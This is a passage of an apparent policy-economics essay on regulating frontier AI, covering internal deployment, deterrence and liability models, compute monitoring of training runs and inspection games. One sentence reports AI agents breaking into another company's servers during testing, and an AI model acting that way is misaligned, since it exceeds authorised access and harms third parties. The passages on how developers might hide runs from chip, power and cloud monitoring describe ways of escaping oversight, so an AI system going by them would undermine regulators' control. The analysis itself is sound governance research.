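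A trial can miss problems that would appear after general release. If one user in 100,000 would try to misuse a system, a random group of 2,500 people has only about a 2.5 per cent chance of including such a person. Experts who play the part of the attacker can fill some of that gap, and in the model, their work is part of the trial. Withdrawal is also probably easier in the model than in practice. A regulator that blocks a system in the model loses the system's benefits but nothing more, so the credibility problem described above never arises. If the regulator would lose more by withdrawing the system than by allowing the harm, the second stage won't change the outcome.

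The policy's success depends even more on where the model begins. The system already exists when the first period opens. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), an earlier version revised in 2024, starts one step sooner, when the developer chooses how far to go beyond the state of the art and pays a development cost it can't recover. More ambitious systems are more useful, but their harm is also more uncertain. Testing and approval together still protect society from the worst consequences of whatever the developer has built, but they no longer guarantee the best outcome, because the developer may choose a level of ambition that doesn't suit society. The earlier version also shows that charging for damage afterwards works badly when the law limits a company's liability, since the company ignores any damage above the limit.

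Both versions assume that the harm to others comes from people using the system and grows with their number, so a system with no users does no harm and a withdrawn system does no further harm. That fits misuse by customers, but not a model that somebody steals before the trial or one that its developer keeps using after the regulator has rejected it. The running example has so far relied on the same assumption. If the regulator blocks a careless system, the developer loses 4 and the public bears only the cost of blocking it.

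## Why penalties at release do not reach internal use

When a regulator blocks a system's release, the developer's staff can still use it, and a developer that expects a refusal can plan for internal use from the start. In the running example, suppose a system is worth W = 7 to the developer if it is never released. (The 10 for a released system already includes any internal use.) Suppose also that careful internal use does the public no harm, while careless internal use harms the public by 5, as much as a careless release does. These figures, like the earlier ones, are hypothetical.

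### A developer that keeps its system

| | Regulator accepts | Regulator blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Develops nothing | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Careful internal use | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Careless internal use | 3, −5 | 3, −5 |
| Careful release | 4, 3 | 1, −1 |
| Careless release | 6, −5 | 3, −6 |

The regulator cannot act when the developer releases nothing, so the payoffs from internal use are the same in both columns. If the regulator blocks every release because it cannot verify precautions, a developer without the internal option builds nothing. With that option, the developer builds a careless system, keeps it for internal use and earns 7 − 4 = 3. Precautions would lower its payoff to 1, and nobody would reward it for taking them. The public loses 5, compared with 0 when the developer builds nothing.

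Internal use also undermines the threat to block. Without internal use, the regulator loses 1 by blocking a careless release but saves the public 5. When the developer uses the blocked system internally, the public loses the 5 anyway and the regulator still loses 1. A regulator free to choose would therefore accept even a release it knew to be careless, and developers who foresaw this would release carelessly and earn 6.

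How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. The regulator still prefers to block if a careless release does at least 1 unit more harm than careless internal use of the same system. The difference is large for fraud by customers, but it may be close to zero for a model that acts without authorization. The calculations below assume that the law requires the regulator to block.

### Two premises and a conclusion

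In outline, the argument against relying on penalties at release runs as follows:

1. The sanction applies only to release.
2. Internal use is profitable without release.
3. So no sanction on release, however large, deters development for internal use.

A developer that uses a careless system internally gets W − c, which does not depend on the size of the fine or the accuracy of the test. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, which depends on the law and on the developer.

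Legislators decide whether a penalty applies only to release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examine a US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which prohibits developers from deploying systems that do not comply with it. The bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so the prohibition does not cover a system that the developer keeps in-house. But the bill also requires every developer of advanced AI to give the government its code, training data and model weights on request. A company that refused would break the law even if it never released anything.

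That duty helps only if the government knows whom to ask and about what. As Kwon and Casper point out, a company could breach the duty by running a very capable internal system for years, and the government would find out only from a whistleblower or a later release. Some enacted laws explicitly mention internal use, but they have the same problem. Regulators can therefore punish only what they learn about, so the premise still holds in a weaker form.

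Drafting a rule for internal use is also hard because internal use often has no clear beginning. A model can pass gradually from an experiment to something the whole company relies on. Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on what a system does, for example whether it does important work or has access to sensitive infrastructure. Regulators would have to rely on the developer's own account for much of this. A limit on the computation a company uses to run an unapproved model would be easier to verify, but it might restrict harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

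The evidence that internal use is profitable comes mostly from what companies say about themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that AI wrote about 90 per cent of the company's code. Sam Altman of OpenAI set a goal of having a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Kwon and Casper add uses outside research, such as analysing detailed data on users' behaviour or planning business strategy with confidential information. None of this establishes that internal use alone would repay the cost of a frontier model, though internal use does so in the example, where W is 7 and c is 4.

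The premise can be weaker for some developers. A company that builds a model only for internal use needs W to exceed c. But a company that built its model to sell has already spent the 4 by the time the regulator blocks the model, so it will use it internally as long as this brings in more than it costs to run. Blocking a finished model can therefore lead to internal use even when nobody would have built the model for that purpose.

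Penalties at release still influence whether developers release their systems and how much care they take with those they do release. Some developers will also take internal precautions out of self-interest. A company will pay for better security without a regulator if poor security would cost it more in stolen secrets or sabotaged work. Kwon and Casper doubt that this incentive is strong enough, because isolating a model from the internet, restricting access and vetting suppliers all slow a company down while its rivals move quickly.

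### The effect on the release test

Without internal use, a test that catches one careless system in five was enough to make precautions worthwhile. Suppose the regulator again accepts systems that pass and blocks those that fail. A careful developer still gets 4. A careless one earns 10 if its system passes and keeps the 7 from internal use if it fails, which happens with probability d. It therefore expects

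10(1 − d) + 7d − 4 = 6 − 3d.

Precautions pay if 4 is at least 6 − 3d, or

d ≥ k / (V − W) = 2 / 3.

The test now has to catch two careless systems in three. Failing used to cost the developer the whole 10, and now it costs only the difference between releasing a system and keeping it. The more useful a system is inside the company, the better the test has to be:

| Value of internal use (W) | Loss from failing the test (V − W) | Accuracy needed |
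|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | No test is accurate enough |

A fine for failing makes up for a weak test. If the developer must pay F = 15 whenever a system fails, the careless developer expects 6 − 18d, and the accuracy needed is k / (V − W + F) = 2/18, or 1/9, which is lower than the original 0.2.

But the fine affects only developers that submit a system. A careful release earns V − c − k, and careless internal use earns W − c, so the developer submits a careful system only if k is no more than V − W = 3, whatever the fine. Suppose the regulator tightens its standard so that precautions cost 3.5 instead of 2. A careful release then earns 2.5. With the fine and a test that catches one careless system in five, a careless release earns 6 − 3.6 = 2.4. Internal use without precautions earns 3, so the developer chooses that. The stricter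 standard therefore moves the public from a gain of 3 to a loss of 5. A slow approval process can have the same effect. If precautions still cost 2 but the wait costs the developer 1.5 in lost sales, a careful release again earns 2.5.

False alarms have a similar effect. Let f be the probability that a careful system fails the test. Without a fine, a careful developer expects a payoff of 4 − 3f from seeking release, which is better than the 3 from internal use if f is below one third. With the fine, it expects 4 − 18f and will choose internal use if f exceeds 1/18, or about 5.6 per cent. So the fine lets the regulator use a test that misses many careless systems, but only if the test hardly ever fails a careful one. A second test before the fine is due would help, provided it did not repeat the first test's errors.

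In the example, a carelessly built system does the same harm whether its developer sells it or only uses it internally. In practice, keeping it internal also removes the chance that customers or independent researchers will find its faults.

### When hidden use comes to light later

A company can't be sure of keeping internal use secret. An employee may leave and talk, an accident may lead investigators back to the company, or a later release may show that an earlier model existed. Let v be the probability that careless internal use comes to light in this way, after the event, and let the developer then pay F. (Detection while development is still under way has a different probability, q, and different methods.) Careless internal use now pays 3 − vF, so a developer with no better option stays out only if

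vF ≥ W − c = 3.

At v = 0.1, the fine has to be at least 30, twice the largest available sanction of 15. With a fine of 15, v would have to be at least 0.2.

The economist Gary Becker gave this kind of calculation its standard form. According to Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in another activity. Offenders on this view differ from other people in what they stand to gain and lose, and need no special psychology. If Y is the gain from the offence, p the probability of conviction and f the punishment in money terms, the offender's expected utility is

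p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where U measures how much the offender values each amount. For someone indifferent to risk, only the product pf matters, so halving the chance of conviction and doubling the fine leaves deterrence unchanged. It also saves money on police and courts. Becker found that if all offenders were like this, society would do best with a probability close to zero and a very high punishment.

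The trade depends on offenders' attitudes to risk. Offenders who dislike risk respond more to a rise in the punishment than to an equal percentage rise in the chance of conviction, and the reverse holds for those who enjoy risk. Judges have long believed that the certainty of punishment deters better than its severity, and Becker cited studies of seven American felonies that generally supported them. In his theory, this implies that offenders like risk, but felony statistics are a poor guide to how the boards of AI companies treat risk. He also mentioned that judges or juries may be unwilling to convict offenders who face severe punishment, in which case raising F may lower v.

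Becker's comparison with other activities shows that the necessary sanction depends on the lawful alternatives. The developer whose precautions cost 3.5 gets 2.5 from a careful release and 3 from careless internal use, so an expected sanction of 0.5 is enough to make it choose the careful release. With F = 15, v need only be 1/30. A regulator that makes lawful release quicker or cheaper can therefore deter secret use with a lower chance of discovering it.

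A rule that punishes only carelessness also works with lower values of vF and v. If precautions cost 2 and the law permits careful internal use, which earns 1, vF must be at least 2 and v at least 2/15, or about 0.13. But an investigator must then establish how careful the company was, perhaps years later and from the company's own records.

Kwon and Casper list penalties scaled to a company's revenue, restrictions on release until the company proves that its internal use complies with the rules, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent that use. Fines scaled to revenue work poorly against a developer that sells nothing. A ban on releasing the one system takes away at most V − W = 3, although a ban on all of a company's products could hurt much more. Personal liability doesn't depend on the company's sales. All of these penalties require someone to discover the violation,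 and Kwon and Casper consider whistleblower protection essential because insiders may be the only reliable source.

### Sanctions that developers cannot pay

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate two problems that earlier writers had treated as one. Some people who cause harm escape detection, and some cannot pay. In the example, a low v represents escape and the limit of 15 inability to pay. The regulator faces both problems at once, and their effects multiply. No sanction, however large, would work if v were zero, and even certain discovery would fail if the developer had nothing to lose.

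A developer is judgment-proof if it cannot pay a sanction large enough to deter it, or if the law shields it from one. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School, gives the example of someone with assets of $30,000, who treats a liability of $100,000 "identically" with one of $30,000. An electric utility worth a hundred million dollars might build a nuclear plant that could do billions in damage, and might then spend too little on safety, because it can't lose more than it owns.

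Shavell compares two rules. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for any accident it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. For this comparison only, suppose that careless internal use causes an accident costing 25 with probability 0.2, an expected loss of 5. Suppose also that precautions halve the probability instead of removing the risk, and that courts trace every accident to the developer. Precautions cost 2 and reduce the expected loss by 2.5, so they are worth taking.

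Under strict liability, a developer that can pay the full 25 takes precautions costing 2, because they reduce its expected damages by 2.5. A developer that can pay only 15 doesn't take them, because they save it only 0.1 × 15 = 1.5. A negligence rule restores the incentive, because taking precautions frees the same developer from liability altogether, which saves it 0.2 × 15 = 3. Shavell proves more generally that, under negligence, injurers begin to take proper care while their assets are still smaller than the harm they might do. The rule is harder to apply to hidden internal use, because a court would have to reconstruct precautions that no outsider saw.

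Governments could also make developers insure themselves. The premium makes the developer account for the whole expected harm, and if the insurer can observe precautions and price them, the developer takes the right amount of care. If the insurer cannot, Shavell shows that compulsory insurance can make matters worse, since a fully insured company no longer risks even its own assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) also considers whether insurers can observe and price precautions. Unlike a regulator that sees only releases, an insurer can refuse to sell a policy unless the developer lets it inspect. But a developer that hides its internal use will presumably hide it from the insurer too.

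Requiring a minimum level of assets is a blunter remedy. In Shavell's example of a chemical plant, expected losses are about $100,000 but actual losses could reach several million, so a high minimum would exclude firms that could easily pay for the expected losses. The law can also extend liability to a parent company or another party with money and some control over the developer. It can also threaten executives with prison, which works even when the company has no assets, although imprisonment is costly to society.

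### Acting before the harm

A government can regulate a developer's conduct in advance instead of making the developer pay after harm occurs. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four considerations in choosing between the two: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Some considerations favour regulating internal use of AI in advance, and others favour relying on liability. Developers know far more about their models than regulators do, which favours letting them choose precautions and holding them liable for harm. Administrative cost also favours liability. Shavell (2012) shows in a model that a negligence rule is cheaper to enforce than regulation, because courts examine conduct only after harm occurs, while inspectors must check it regardless. But a developer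 may be unable to pay for a very large accident, and victims may never trace a smaller one to an unreleased model. Both problems favour regulation in advance. Shavell's working paper *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) concludes that governments should directly constrain activities with serious health or environmental hazards.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. Regulators set imperfect standards because they lack knowledge, and liability gives imperfect incentives because injurers escape suit or can't pay.

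Advance regulation is harder to apply to internal use, however, than to the nuclear plant in Shavell's example, which an inspector can find. A rule about precautions during internal use is no better than liability if the regulator doesn't know that the use is taking place. The advantage of regulating early comes from inspecting early, so a government gains little by making a duty begin sooner if it doesn't give anyone the means to check compliance.

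### Punishing attempts and preparation

Criminal law has long dealt with dangerous conduct that has not yet done harm. Shavell (1990), in *Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts*, argues that punishing failed attempts increases deterrence because it raises the expected sanction. Suppose that careless internal use of AI leads to harm that investigators can trace only one time in twenty. A penalty of 15 that depends on harm then has an expected value of 0.75. If the law also punishes careless use that comes to light without harm, and the total probability of punishment rises to 0.2, the expected penalty reaches the necessary 3. Shavell argues that a fully informed court should base the sanction on the harm that could have resulted. A less informed court would also have to estimate how likely the attempt was to succeed.

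According to *Punishing Attempts*, some utilitarians have doubted that punishing attempts as well as completed crimes adds anything, because people who attempt a crime expect to succeed and so consider only the penalty for the completed crime. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed that this argument is fallacious. The argument is even weaker against penalties for carelessness. A careless developer expects no accident, so it will give less weight to a penalty that depends on an accident than to one that depends on being careless.

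In a burglary, buying a crowbar is preparation and forcing the window is an attempt. Criminal law usually punishes attempts but not preparation, partly because preparation often has an innocent explanation and partly because the person may still change his mind. *Legal and Moral Problems in Criminal Attempts*, a thesis, urges courts to abolish this distinction and finds no rational basis for the nearly universal practice of punishing attempts less than completed crimes.

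The usual caution about punishing preparation makes sense for training AI models. Nearly every training run has a lawful purpose, and a regulator can't tell from the run whether the developer intends a careless release. Punishing training as heavily as a careless release would also remove a reason to stop, because a developer that had already incurred the penalty would lose nothing more by releasing the model. Legislators can avoid guessing at intentions by making a specific omission an offence, such as failing to secure the weights of a model above a certain size, much as they forbid storing explosives without a permit.

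Careless internal use is dangerous in itself when a company's agents can break into another company's servers during testing, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Treating internal use as mere preparation assumes that release is the offence, but the case for punishing careless internal use does not depend on what the developer meant to do next.

### Sales, automated research and the state

A company that needs sales revenue to pay for its next training run is the hardest case for the argument about internal use. Suppose such a company gets only W = 3 from a system it can't sell. It would lose 1 by developing the system for internal use alone, so it won't start unless it expects to release. A test at release then has to catch only 2/7 (about 29 per cent) of careless systems. Penalties at release can therefore affect this company's decision before it begins. If it has already built the system, though,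 it still gets 3 from internal use if release is refused.

The company also doesn't have to sell the model it finds most useful. It can fund a new model with income from an older one or with investors' money. It needs enough revenue overall, but it can make the example's comparison between releasing and keeping a model separately for each one. OpenAI and Anthropic were both selling products while, according to the 2026 reports, they were holding back stronger models.

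If a developer uses its model to automate AI research, W rises. If W is 9, careless internal use earns 5 and a careful release earns only 4, so the developer keeps the system internal however accurate the test is. An expected sanction of 1 on internal use would still move it to a careful release. If it has no lawful alternative, deterrence requires an expected sanction of 5, so with a fine of 15, v must be at least one third. If release also gives ideas to rivals, V may fall below W, and the developer would keep the system internal even without a regulator.

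Hidden internal use is harder to deter because the developer benefits from faster research immediately and can build on it, while a fine comes later and does not grow with the benefit. By the time an investigator discovers the use, the company may already have built several successors with the model.

A state laboratory has no customers to lose and might never plan a release. A fine would move money from one part of the government to another, and the laboratory may be legally immune. In the example's terms, F is close to zero, so even certain discovery would not deter it. Stix and colleagues mention that AI companies may merge with government projects or come under partial state control, and they expect the concerns about internal deployment to remain much the same. People whose authority does not depend on fines could control a state laboratory, such as legislators who approve its budget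 or inspectors with access to it. Officials might also face personal criminal liability. These measures all depend on the state being willing to restrain its own project, and another country's regulator would have none of these powers.

### Commercial pressure to release early

Competition may keep the problem small. A company that holds back a good model risks losing customers to a rival, so regulators might see most important systems soon enough. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this pressure with two firms, each of which has a system that may be unsafe. Each firm either releases its system now or first tests it privately for one period. A safe system earns 1 per period if it has the whole market. An unsafe one makes its maker liable for L and then leaves the market. A firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market if the other releases later.

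In a hypothetical example, each system is unsafe with probability 0.2, L is 5, private testing finds every fault, the two periods count equally, and the first firm to release keeps 80 per cent of the market. A firm that releases alone expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 in the first period. But if both systems are safe, it will have 30 percentage points more of the later market than if both firms had waited. When the systems share enough technology that both are safe with probability 0.72, this advantage is worth 0.3 × 0.72 = 0.216, so releasing early leaves the firm 0.016 better off than waiting. The rival makes the same calculation, so both release untested systems, share the market equally, and each end up 0.1 worse off than if both had waited.

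If the risks are independent, the probability that both systems are safe drops to 0.64, and the advantage is worth only 0.192. Early release is then worthwhile only for a firm that expects its rival to release early too. Choi and colleagues attribute such a rush to "fear of missing out". In either case, the regulator sees the systems early because the firms have skipped testing. Commercial pressure shortens internal use but makes releases more dangerous.

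In the model, a firm may also prefer to let its rival release first and learn from what goes wrong, if private tests are poor. The model leaves out the value of internal use, so a firm that waits earns nothing in the first period. In the numerical example with related systems, a firm gains 0.116 by releasing early when its rival does so. If keeping the system secret were worth more than that, neither firm would release early.

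Some of the sources of first-mover advantage that Choi and colleagues cite require a release. Users supply data that improves the model, and customers who have built their work around one company's product find it hard to switch. But Choi and colleagues also say that a company with better internal models than its rivals makes faster progress, and it can have that advantage without any customers.

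So far, developers have usually used models internally for only weeks or months before release, but Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and staff at the leading developers have reportedly debated keeping future models internal. Competition obliges a company to sell a model at least as good as its rivals' models, but the company can still keep a better one for internal use. The regulator may then learn from each release about a model that the developer's staff have already replaced.

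## Compute monitoring and the detection of training runs

A large training run needs a building full of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town, and outsiders can observe some of this while the run is under way. Compute monitoring means inferring or verifying training runs from chips, data centres, power use or cloud records. It can reveal a run early enough for a regulator to send an inspector before the developer has benefited from the model, but it does not reveal whether the developer is careful.

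### Why large runs leave traces

The run described earlier, 3 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips over 90 days, would draw about 100 megawatts if the chips resemble Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre model. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers usually put them close together. Their production also depends on only a few companies. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

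In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) used these facts to design a verification system with three parts. (Chinchilla is a language model.) First, each chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware, would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory. Second, the developer would keep a transcript of each run at the data centre, with its data, settings and intermediate weights, so that inspectors could check that the run produced those snapshots. Third, governments would track chips from the factory onwards, so that no company could stockpile them without inspectors knowing.

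Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. Suppose a run uses a share x of a company's chips, and each of those chips saves a snapshot every ten days on average. Over a month, about 95 per cent of them will save at least one. An inspector who examines s chips at random then misses the run with probability

(1 − 0.95x)^s.

If the run occupies 4 per cent of the company's chips, 60 inspections reduce the chance of missing it to just under 10 per cent. Shavit also gives a figure of 60 inspections for a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, spread over a year, at a company with 100,000 chips like the H100. To catch a run the size of GPT-3, a 2020 language model that took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, inspectors would have to examine some 24,000 chips a year at the same company. Sampling therefore suits very large runs. A run of twice the legal limit is lawful for its first half, and a snapshot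 from that half does not prove a violation, so sampling works reliably only for runs at least that large.

Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors worldwide could detect a training run of 10^25 FLOP within a month of its end, with 90 per cent probability. The International Atomic Energy Agency had slightly more inspectors than that in 2021. The estimate assumed ten million chips. Koopmanschap and Barten put the number in 2026 at about 20 million. Under the same formula, twice as many chips of the same speed would require twice as many inspectors.

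A year after Shavit, Girish Sastry and colleagues made the general case for regulating AI through computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises the properties that make compute attractive to regulators: outsiders can detect it, governments can deny people access to it, and anyone can measure it in FLOP. Data and algorithms are harder to detect, restrict and measure. But Sastry and colleagues also called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative", and much of the later work has tried to find out which parts of the idea regulators could use now.

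### Chip sales and location

Sales records show who bought chips and how many. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that around a million chips would remain unaccounted for, enough for ten runs like the one above. Ownership is easier to establish than location. Epoch has matched only about 15 per cent of the chips to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites.

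These records exist, but they become less reliable with each resale. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) consider how the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, could check where chips end up. Based on their own judgment rather than tests, they rate checks of shipping documents as weak, visits by inspectors as strong but expensive, and timing checks of a chip's location as strong and cheaper. In a timing check, a server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which returns a reply that only it can sign. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because light travels only 3,000 kilometres in that time and the signal must make a round trip.

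Engineers have built a rough prototype of this location check for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own version. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported chips, passed a US House committee in March 2026. The method works only once someone has installed and connected the chip. It can show that a chip is in Malaysia, for example, but not whether the chip is training a model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather.

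### Data-centre power and imagery

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's cooperation, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled plants that look out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits into a shipping container. In the one study Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, an automatic classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out undiscovered sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

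Imagery shows that a building exists and roughly how large it is. Electricity records show how much power it uses, though smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady amounts of power. As of 2026, utilities and analysts already have both kinds of evidence, but neither kind shows what the chips are doing.

A faster power meter might distinguish training from inference, the use of a finished model to answer users' requests. In training, thousands of chips alternate between calculating together and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. During inference, the chips have no common rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector that follows the training rhythm even when it drifts. It needs only a meter that takes two readings a second, attached to the supply cable outside the operator's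 control. On five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that nobody was trying to hide, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases.

Kimpson and colleagues' result fills a gap, since in April 2026 Ansari could find no published study of how often power-based detection gives false alarms. But they tested their detector on simulated data, not on recordings from a real data centre. The detector responds to a regular cycle rather than to training itself, so other work with a similar rhythm also sets it off. It also cannot distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. For now it is a promising proposal, and the obvious next step is a trial at a working data centre.

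### Cloud providers' customer records

When a company rents chips from a cloud provider, the provider's billing records show which customer rented how many chips and for how long. An auditor can estimate the FLOP from these records, as for the example run. Providers also see how busy the chips are and how much data they exchange. In one test that Ansari cites, software used such indicators to recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, in a cloud where nobody was trying to mislead it. Ansari therefore classes cloud records as usable today.

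Audits based on these records are still a proposal. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers could report each large customer's total twice a year, and that auditors could compare a customer's declared purpose with its known business. As of July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate access to chips through the cloud, although a bill before Congress would allow such regulation. A more serious limitation is that cloud records cover only rented chips. A frontier developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to keep records on it, and the records of a customer that uses several providers are complete only if those providers share them.

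### Logs on chips and training transcripts

Both technical parts of Shavit's scheme remain research projects. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and someone who controls the machine can alter their readings. A counter that a regulator could trust would have to resist tampering by an owner with unlimited physical access. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and another four years before enough chips have it. The chips already in use may never have it. For now, regulators in Europe, the United States and Britain have to rely on the compute figures that developers report.

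A count of operations would show the size of a run, but a transcript could show much more, including whether the developer trained on particular data or how much reinforcement learning it used. Shavit proposed checking the transcript against the chip's snapshot of the weights using a hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if any part of the file changes. The chip would store the hash of its snapshot, and the developer would later have to produce a transcript that leads to weights with the same hash. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so inspectors would repeat only parts of it, on computers that both sides trust and without seeing the data. Nobody has yet proved that a developer couldn't forge a transcript that passes these tests.

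Two proposals start with easier tasks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) leaves the chips unchanged and records the traffic between a whole cluster and the outside world, as raw evidence for later checks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) would have inspectors review the code and data of training on monitored clusters. Neither covers chips outside the monitored sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and found that most paid more attention to supervising known facilities than to finding unknown ones, which they consider the harder problem.

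A determined operator can evade any of these methods to some extent, though not always easily. The most effective disguise Kimpson and colleagues tried failed in at least 87 per cent of runs over a day, and in small trials it needed about two to four times as much computation to get the same result.

### Early detection in the running example

Suppose that the law requires developers to declare large training runs. Hiding one is then an offence however careful the developer is, and nobody has to reconstruct its precautions years later. Let q be the probability that the regulator finds hidden development while it is under way. If it does, it stops the work, so the developer loses the 7 from internal use and pays the fine of 15 as well as the 4 it has already spent. The developer expects

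7(1 − q) − 15q − 4 = 3 − 22q.

Hidden development stops being worthwhile when q, the probability of early discovery, reaches 3/22, or about 14 per cent. If discovery comes only after the developer has taken the benefits, the threshold is 3/15, or 20 per cent. In general, early discovery lowers the threshold from (W − c)/F to (W − c)/(W + F) because the developer also loses the benefit.

The timing of discovery matters most for a developer that cannot be fined. With F = 0, later discovery never deters, but early discovery does if q is at least 3/7, or 43 per cent, and someone has the authority to stop the run. That second condition is hard to meet for a state laboratory.

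Discovering a run very early deters the developer slightly less than discovering it late. If the regulator steps in when the developer has spent only 2 of the 4, the developer saves the other 2, and the threshold rises to 15 per cent. Stopping a run early is still better for the public. The threshold drops sharply if the developer has a lawful alternative that is nearly as good. The developer in the earlier example that could earn 2.5 from a careful release gains only 0.5 by hiding, so a q of about 2.3 per cent is enough to deter it.

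Even a detector that finds 96 per cent of runs may not bring q to 14 per cent, because q also depends on whether the regulator is monitoring the right building and acts on an alarm. Suppose the regulator has meters at a random 20 per cent of the possible sites, and developers don't know which. Suppose also that each meter detects 90 per cent of runs at its site, and that the regulator follows up 80 per cent of alarms in time. Then q is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 14.4 per cent, only just enough. Wider coverage would raise q much more than a better detector would.

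### The inspection game

The regulator also needs an incentive to inspect. Suppose an inspection lowers its payoff by 0.5 and always finds any hidden training run. Finding the run prevents the system from doing harm of 5 to the public. The developer and the regulator choose at the same time, and the developer's payoff is listed first.

| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
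| Developer hides nothing | 0, −0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Developer hides a run | −19, −0.5 | 3, −5 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If developers never hide training runs, inspections waste money and the regulator stops inspecting. Developers then start hiding runs, which makes inspections worthwhile again. In equilibrium, each side therefore chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options.

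If a share h of developers hide a run, an inspection has an average benefit of 5h and a cost of 0.5. The regulator is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when h = 0.5/5, so 10 per cent of developers hide. If the regulator inspects a share q of developers, they are indifferent between hiding and not hiding when 3 − 22q = 0, so it inspects about 14 per cent of them. How often developers hide, or the regulator inspects, depends entirely on the other side's costs and benefits.

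If the fine doubles to 30, developers are indifferent when 3 − 37q = 0, and the regulator inspects only about 8 per cent of them. Ten per cent still hide, and because there are fewer inspections, slightly more hidden runs go undiscovered. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties", but also cites laboratory experiments that partly contradict it. People inspected less when penalties were higher, as the theory predicts, but offenders responded to the penalties more than it predicts. Larger fines therefore probably do reduce hiding, but by less than they would if inspections stayed the same.

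The theory suggests that making inspections cheaper is a more reliable remedy. If an inspection costs 0.1 instead of 0.5, only 2 per cent of developers hide training runs. Accuracy also matters, because if an inspection finds only half of the hidden runs, 20 per cent of developers hide runs and the regulator has to inspect 27 per cent of developers.

### Committing to inspect

The regulator does better if it can announce an inspection rate and keep to it. Suppose it promises to inspect 14 per cent of developers, slightly more than 3/22. Hiding a run then has a negative expected payoff, so no developer does it. The regulator spends 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.07 per developer. Without the promise, it lost an average of 0.5 per developer from inspections and the harm it failed to prevent. A larger fine is now also useful, because the regulator can promise to inspect 8.2 per cent instead of 14 and still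 deter everyone.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, traces this idea, called inspector leadership, to the mathematician Michael Maschler, who published it in 1966. In von Stengel's version, an inspector has a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period, and the other side can count them. Suppose there is one visit for the four quarters of a year, and that the penalty for a violation equals the gain from getting away with one. The inspector should then visit in the first quarter with probability 1/5. If the visit is still unused, the probability rises to 1/4 in the second quarter and 1/3 in the third, and the inspector certainly uses it in the fourth. The inspector need not know whether earlier violations have gone unnoticed, which is fortunate, because a regulator watching for hidden runs would not know. If the inspector commits to the schedule, the other side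 obeys the law as long as any visits remain. An unused visit therefore has value, and a regulator that spends its whole budget by June gives developers a free autumn.

The promise to inspect is hard to keep for the same reason that a threat to block a release is hard to carry out. Once every developer complies, each inspection costs 0.5 and finds nothing, so the finance ministry will have a reason to cut inspections. A legal minimum number of inspections, or a fixed budget that the regulator can spend only on them, would make the promise more credible.

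A regulator can commit to an inspection rate without publishing which sites it will inspect. *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (Kuhle, 2024) analyses contests in which each side prepares a move, gets an unreliable signal of what the other is preparing, and may change its plan. One side wins if the moves match and the other if they differ. If the first player's signals are right three times in four and the second's two times in three, the first wins 60 per cent of the time. If the second player's signals were no better than a coin toss, the first would win 75 per cent of the time. An inspector therefore gains by seeing more of the developer's preparations and by revealing less of its own.

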